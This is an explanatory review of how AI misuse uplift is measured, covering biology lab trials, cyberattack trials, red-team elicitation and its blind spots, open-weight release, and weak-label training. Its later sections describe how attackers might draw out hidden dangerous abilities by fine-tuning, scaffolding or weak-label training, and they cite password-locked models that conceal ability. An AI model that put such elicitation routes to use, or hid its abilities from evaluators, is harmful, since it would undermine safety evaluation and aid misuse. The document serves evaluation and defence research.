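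People often use "uplift" less precisely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers usually mean a gain in ability that could create risk, while researchers who study human performance mean any gain. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main term because the word alone doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect.

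Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the two chances of success instead of subtracting them. The ratio makes it easier to compare tasks measured in different units, but it hides how common success is. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5. Over 1,000 attempts, the first would add four successes and the second 400.

The ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. This sign is unreliable in a small trial because even if none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as 14%.

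### The same model used badly and used well

The numbers in this example are invented. A task requires working out a correct plan and then carrying it out by hand. A model gets 90% of planning questions right when an evaluator asks them, and novices with only the internet get 10% right. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a wrong plan never succeeds.

| | Internet only | Model, used badly | Same model, used well |
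|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a correct plan | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of carrying out a correct plan | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| Uplift | | 2 points | 38 points |

In the middle column, the novice asks vague questions, leaves out details and can't tell good advice from bad. The model scores nine times as high as the novice on planning but raises the novice's chance of success by only 2 percentage points. In the last column, the novice has learned to give the model the full context and to send it photographs when something goes wrong, so the model also helps with the practical work.

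The evaluator's score for the model is 90% in both cases. Better elicitation by the evaluator might raise it to 95%, but this would hardly affect a novice who reaches a correct plan only 20% of the time. The practical work also limits how much good advice can help. If the chance of carrying out a plan stayed at 20%, even a novice who matched the evaluator's 90% would succeed only 18% of the time.

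### The 2025 laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site measured both terms of the formula in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use any language model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

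Over eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved this, so the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −10 to +7.

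This result makes a very large uplift unlikely for these users and models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect". Too few people succeeded for the trial to distinguish no uplift from a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

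Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should guard mainly against false reassurance. They say researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would be dangerous, such as a fivefold increase, recruit enough people to detect it, and then test whether the results rule it out. By the fivefold standard, the Active Site trial is reassuring, since its 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. But the interval includes a doubling, which would matter if many people were trying.

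The models looked more useful on intermediate results. Among people who had them, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

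Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) that such a trial measures a model's capability together with participants' ability to use it. The trial may therefore underestimate what people could do with more practice, or with tools that others later build around the model. More use alone would not have been enough, because the people who used models most did no better at growing cells.

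The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. Real attackers would probably succeed less often both with and without a model, so it's unclear whether the trial overstates or understates the uplift.

### What went wrong in the DNA task

A popular explanation for the low success rates is that novices lack tacit knowledge, or hands-on know-how, so they will spoil an experiment even if a model describes it perfectly. SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, tested this by examining the participants' notebooks and conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports the results.

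They focused on assembling DNA. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and decide on a suitable method of joining them. A model could in principle solve all of this part, because it only requires analyzing the sequences.

In the original data, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had apparently chosen correctly, but only 12 produced the right DNA. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, so the low number of successes did not necessarily mean that most people had failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out which pieces each person had joined in their last attempt.

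| Model users who | Original data | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| chose the right pieces and method | not separated | 29 |
| succeeded | 12 | 12 |

More than half of the 60 therefore started lab work with a plan that could not succeed. Among the 29 whose plan could have succeeded, 41% did, about twice the 21% that the original data implied.

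Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The figure of 31 people out of 60 counts what people did, so it is not an error rate for the models. Some of those people may have misunderstood good advice or left out information that the model needed. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in the transcripts, where models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. DNA assembly was also the only task that fewer people completed with models than without.

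According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and they cope much better with poor prompts than the 2025 models did. Uplift for novices may therefore have risen since the trial, even if novices are no better at asking questions.

This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation but doesn't rule it out. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, and those 29 may have been more able than the rest. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. Those 25 would be a third of the group with models, but this estimate covers only one of the three core tasks.

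Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. SecureBio estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues conclude that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection against misuse. The trial supports them on basic skills, since more than half of the people without models taught themselves to grow cells within eight weeks, far more than the organisers had expected.

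But skills that people can learn from videos leave less for a model to add. If a barrier is low for everyone, the second term of the formula is high and the uplift is small, even though the overall danger is greater. A model can help most with the parts that are hard to learn elsewhere. In the trial, these included analysing DNA sequences, which the models of the time often got wrong.

### How much novices leave unused

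A model can't do bench work alone, so researchers can't tell from a laboratory trial how much of its ability the participants failed to use. On written and computer tasks, they can also test the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study test people without the model, people with it, and the model alone. They also propose a synergy ratio, which divides the score of people using the model by the score of the person alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. A value below 1 means that the combination scored lower than the better of the two alone, so if the model was the better one, adding the person lowered the score.

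Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet.

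The models often did better without the novices. The last column gives the synergy ratio.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.5 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.3 |

The last result is the least reliable, because a few participants found some of the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. The scores for models alone came from plain prompts with no examples, so careful elicitation might have raised them. Novices were probably further from the models' best performance than the table shows.

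One reason may be that novices didn't trust the models enough. More than four in five tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, following a model's advice about DNA could waste weeks of work. Novices should defer when the model is right more often than they are, but they usually can't tell when that is. As models make fewer mistakes, people who simply follow their suggestions will get closer to the models' full ability, so uplift can grow without anyone becoming more skilled.

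Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a trial for UK AISI in which 157 people attempted simulated cyberattacks, half of them with AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports mostly insignificant uplift, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first few steps, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Half of the people with AI met refusals, so these results apply to models with their public safeguards.

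Later models have made those results a poor guide to current risk. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over UK AISI's hardest test network with no human help, though without safeguards or active defenders. When a model can do the whole task, an attacker's skill at prompting matters much less. The model's success rate is then a reasonable estimate of the first term in the formula, and the second term is close to zero for a novice. In biology, someone still has to do the practical work, so a model's score is a less direct measure of what a novice could achieve with it.

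### A red team in place of the attackers

Trials with people take too long to run before every release. According to METR's post, the Active Site trial cost \$1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores, using past trials to estimate the relationship. Such predictions would be very uncertain, because there have been so few trials and models now score well above the ones tested in them.

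A quicker way is to have a red team at least as capable as the attackers stand in for them, which Clymer's post for Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try and could read the same published research. Other methods are needed to bound what the model might do of its own accord when something in ordinary use brings out dangerous behaviour.

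The red team gives an upper limit on the attackers' chance of success with the model, which is only the first term of the formula. The team's own uplift can be smaller than a novice's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises specialists' chance of success from 60% to 70% and novices' from 5% to 45%. The specialists gain 10 points and the novices 40, so an evaluator who reported the specialists' gain would greatly understate the risk from novices. Subtracting the novices' unaided 5% from the specialists' 70% gives a valid but loose upper limit of 65 points on the novices' gain. To calculate this limit, the evaluator needs to know how often novices succeed without the model, and Righetti considers the Active Site trial's estimate of that rate one of the trial's main contributions.

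### Routes that the red team misses

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that evaluators could assess misuse this way if they were better than the attackers, but doubt that current evaluators are. Being better at a task isn't enough, because evaluators must also identify every route to harm that an attacker could use. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important routes or fail to bring out what a model can do.

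Their example of the second failure is from cybersecurity. On a test of a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date, at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them within several attempts. A red team that had stopped at 5% would have badly underestimated the model.

Missed routes are a problem even for a strong team, although a missed route does no harm unless an attacker finds it. Suppose a model enables 20 routes to harm, and the team has a 95% chance of finding each, while a weak attacker has a 10% chance. If all these chances are independent, the team has only a 36% chance of finding all 20 routes, and the attacker has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one that the team missed. With 50 such attackers working separately, the chance that at least one of them finds a missed route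 is about 64%.

This calculation overstates the danger because, in practice, both sides would find the obvious routes first. It still shows that the red team must outperform the attackers as a group, as Clymer's 100 contractors are meant to do, and that a large team may not be enough. If all 100 contractors trained in the same field, they might all overlook the same route. Evaluators could reduce this risk by recruiting from several fields and having small teams work separately.

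The objection is strongest where evaluators know least about what to look for. They can compare the skills of the red team and the attackers fairly directly for a defined task, such as the workflow in the Active Site trial, but for entirely new threats nobody has a list of routes to check the team's work against.

The attacker's resources matter too. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government, whose abilities are also secret. A government may have little reason to spend effort on a model that knows no more than its own specialists. It would have more reason if the model exceeded human ability or made attacks cheap enough to carry out on a much larger scale.

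### Closed models and published weights

While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the red team can fine-tune a helpful-only version of the model for the dangerous task, but attackers have only the public product. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an argument based on these advantages fails if someone steals the weights, and that experts believe determined governments could do so.

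A developer can also tighten a closed model's safeguards if a later test shows more uplift. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but Righetti adds that this reasoning doesn't apply to a release the developer can't reverse.

Publishing the weights is such a release, and attackers can then go on to use methods that nobody had invented when the evaluators did their work. The formula therefore needs a date. Write $S_a(t)$ for a person's chance of success at time $t$ with the published model, and $B_a(t)$ for their chance with everything else available at that time, so that

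$$U_a(t) = S_a(t) - B_a(t).$$

As people publish better scaffolds and training data, $S_a(t)$ rises, and nobody can take those improvements back. But $B_a(t)$ also rises when other developers publish models that are as good or better. The uplift from the original release may then shrink to zero while the attacker's chance of success keeps rising. A developer that compares its model with rival open models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, should therefore also report $S_a(t)$.

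### Weak labels can help an attacker too

If weak-to-strong training can bring out a strong ability with poor labels, an unskilled attacker might manage it as well as the evaluator. But when poor labels are not enough, the evaluator may miss an ability that a skilled attacker would find.

Which half applies depends on how steeply a model's performance rises with the quality of its labels. The table shows two imaginary models that reach the same score when the labels are nearly perfect.

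| Who supplies the labels | Accuracy of labels | Model A after training | Model B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled attacker | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Evaluator's experts | 70% | 78% | 55% |
| Skilled attacker with better information | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The evaluator measures Model A's ability almost correctly, but many people can elicit that ability, so there are many potential attackers. Few people can elicit Model B's ability, which the evaluator underestimates by 25 points. Judging labels by accuracy alone is a simplification, since Burns and colleagues found that the kind of mistake in the labels also matters.

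The first half of the argument depends on several further conditions. The attacker must be able to train the model, which usually requires published or stolen weights, or a fine-tuning service that doesn't screen its customers' data. The attacker's labels must also be accurate enough to show the model what the task is. The weak supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments had been trained on correct answers, which an unskilled attacker would not have. Zhang and colleagues' novices got about 5% of difficult biology problems right without a model, and labels from such people might mainly teach the model their misconceptions.

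For weak-label training to help an attacker, the ability must also be one that the attacker can't get by prompting. A good prompt may be enough once the attacker has a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If prompting falls short, the attacker faces the same problem as the evaluator, because training on weak labels sometimes makes a model worse and neither of them has an answer key to check whether it has. Even with a better plan from the model, the attacker still has to do any practical work.

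For these reasons, the first half seems a fairly weak objection to research on weak-to-strong methods. An unskilled person with a capable model can benefit from it more easily by following its advice than by training it. The objection is stronger if someone skilled trains the model once and publishes the result, because other people could then use the improved model without any labels of their own.

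The second half holds only if the model has the ability. Poor results after training on weak labels may just mean that the model can't do the task. The evaluator's other methods must also fail to elicit the ability, including better prompts, tools and training on harmless tasks with reliable labels. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models meet both conditions in part. They had the ability, and demonstrations from a weaker model often left much of it hidden, while good demonstrations recovered most of it.

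The attacker must also have better information than the evaluator. A developer that recruits leading specialists can make sure few attackers know more than its red team. But an attacker doesn't have to follow the rules that stop evaluators from testing dangerous ideas. In cybersecurity this makes little difference, since evaluators can run attacks on test networks. In biology, an attacker could in principle learn from real outcomes that no evaluator is allowed to observe, although each attempt would take time, skill and money, and could expose the attacker.

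Finally, the skilled attacker has to gain something. A person who can label answers correctly already knows much of what the model's answers would contain, so their uplift may be small even if they bring out an impressive ability. The exception is a task where recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one. A specialist who could never have thought of a plan might still pick it out from thousands of the model's attempts, or train the model to produce more like it. The second half of the argument is most worrying for these tasks, especially for new biological threats, where the evaluator's own labels are weakest.
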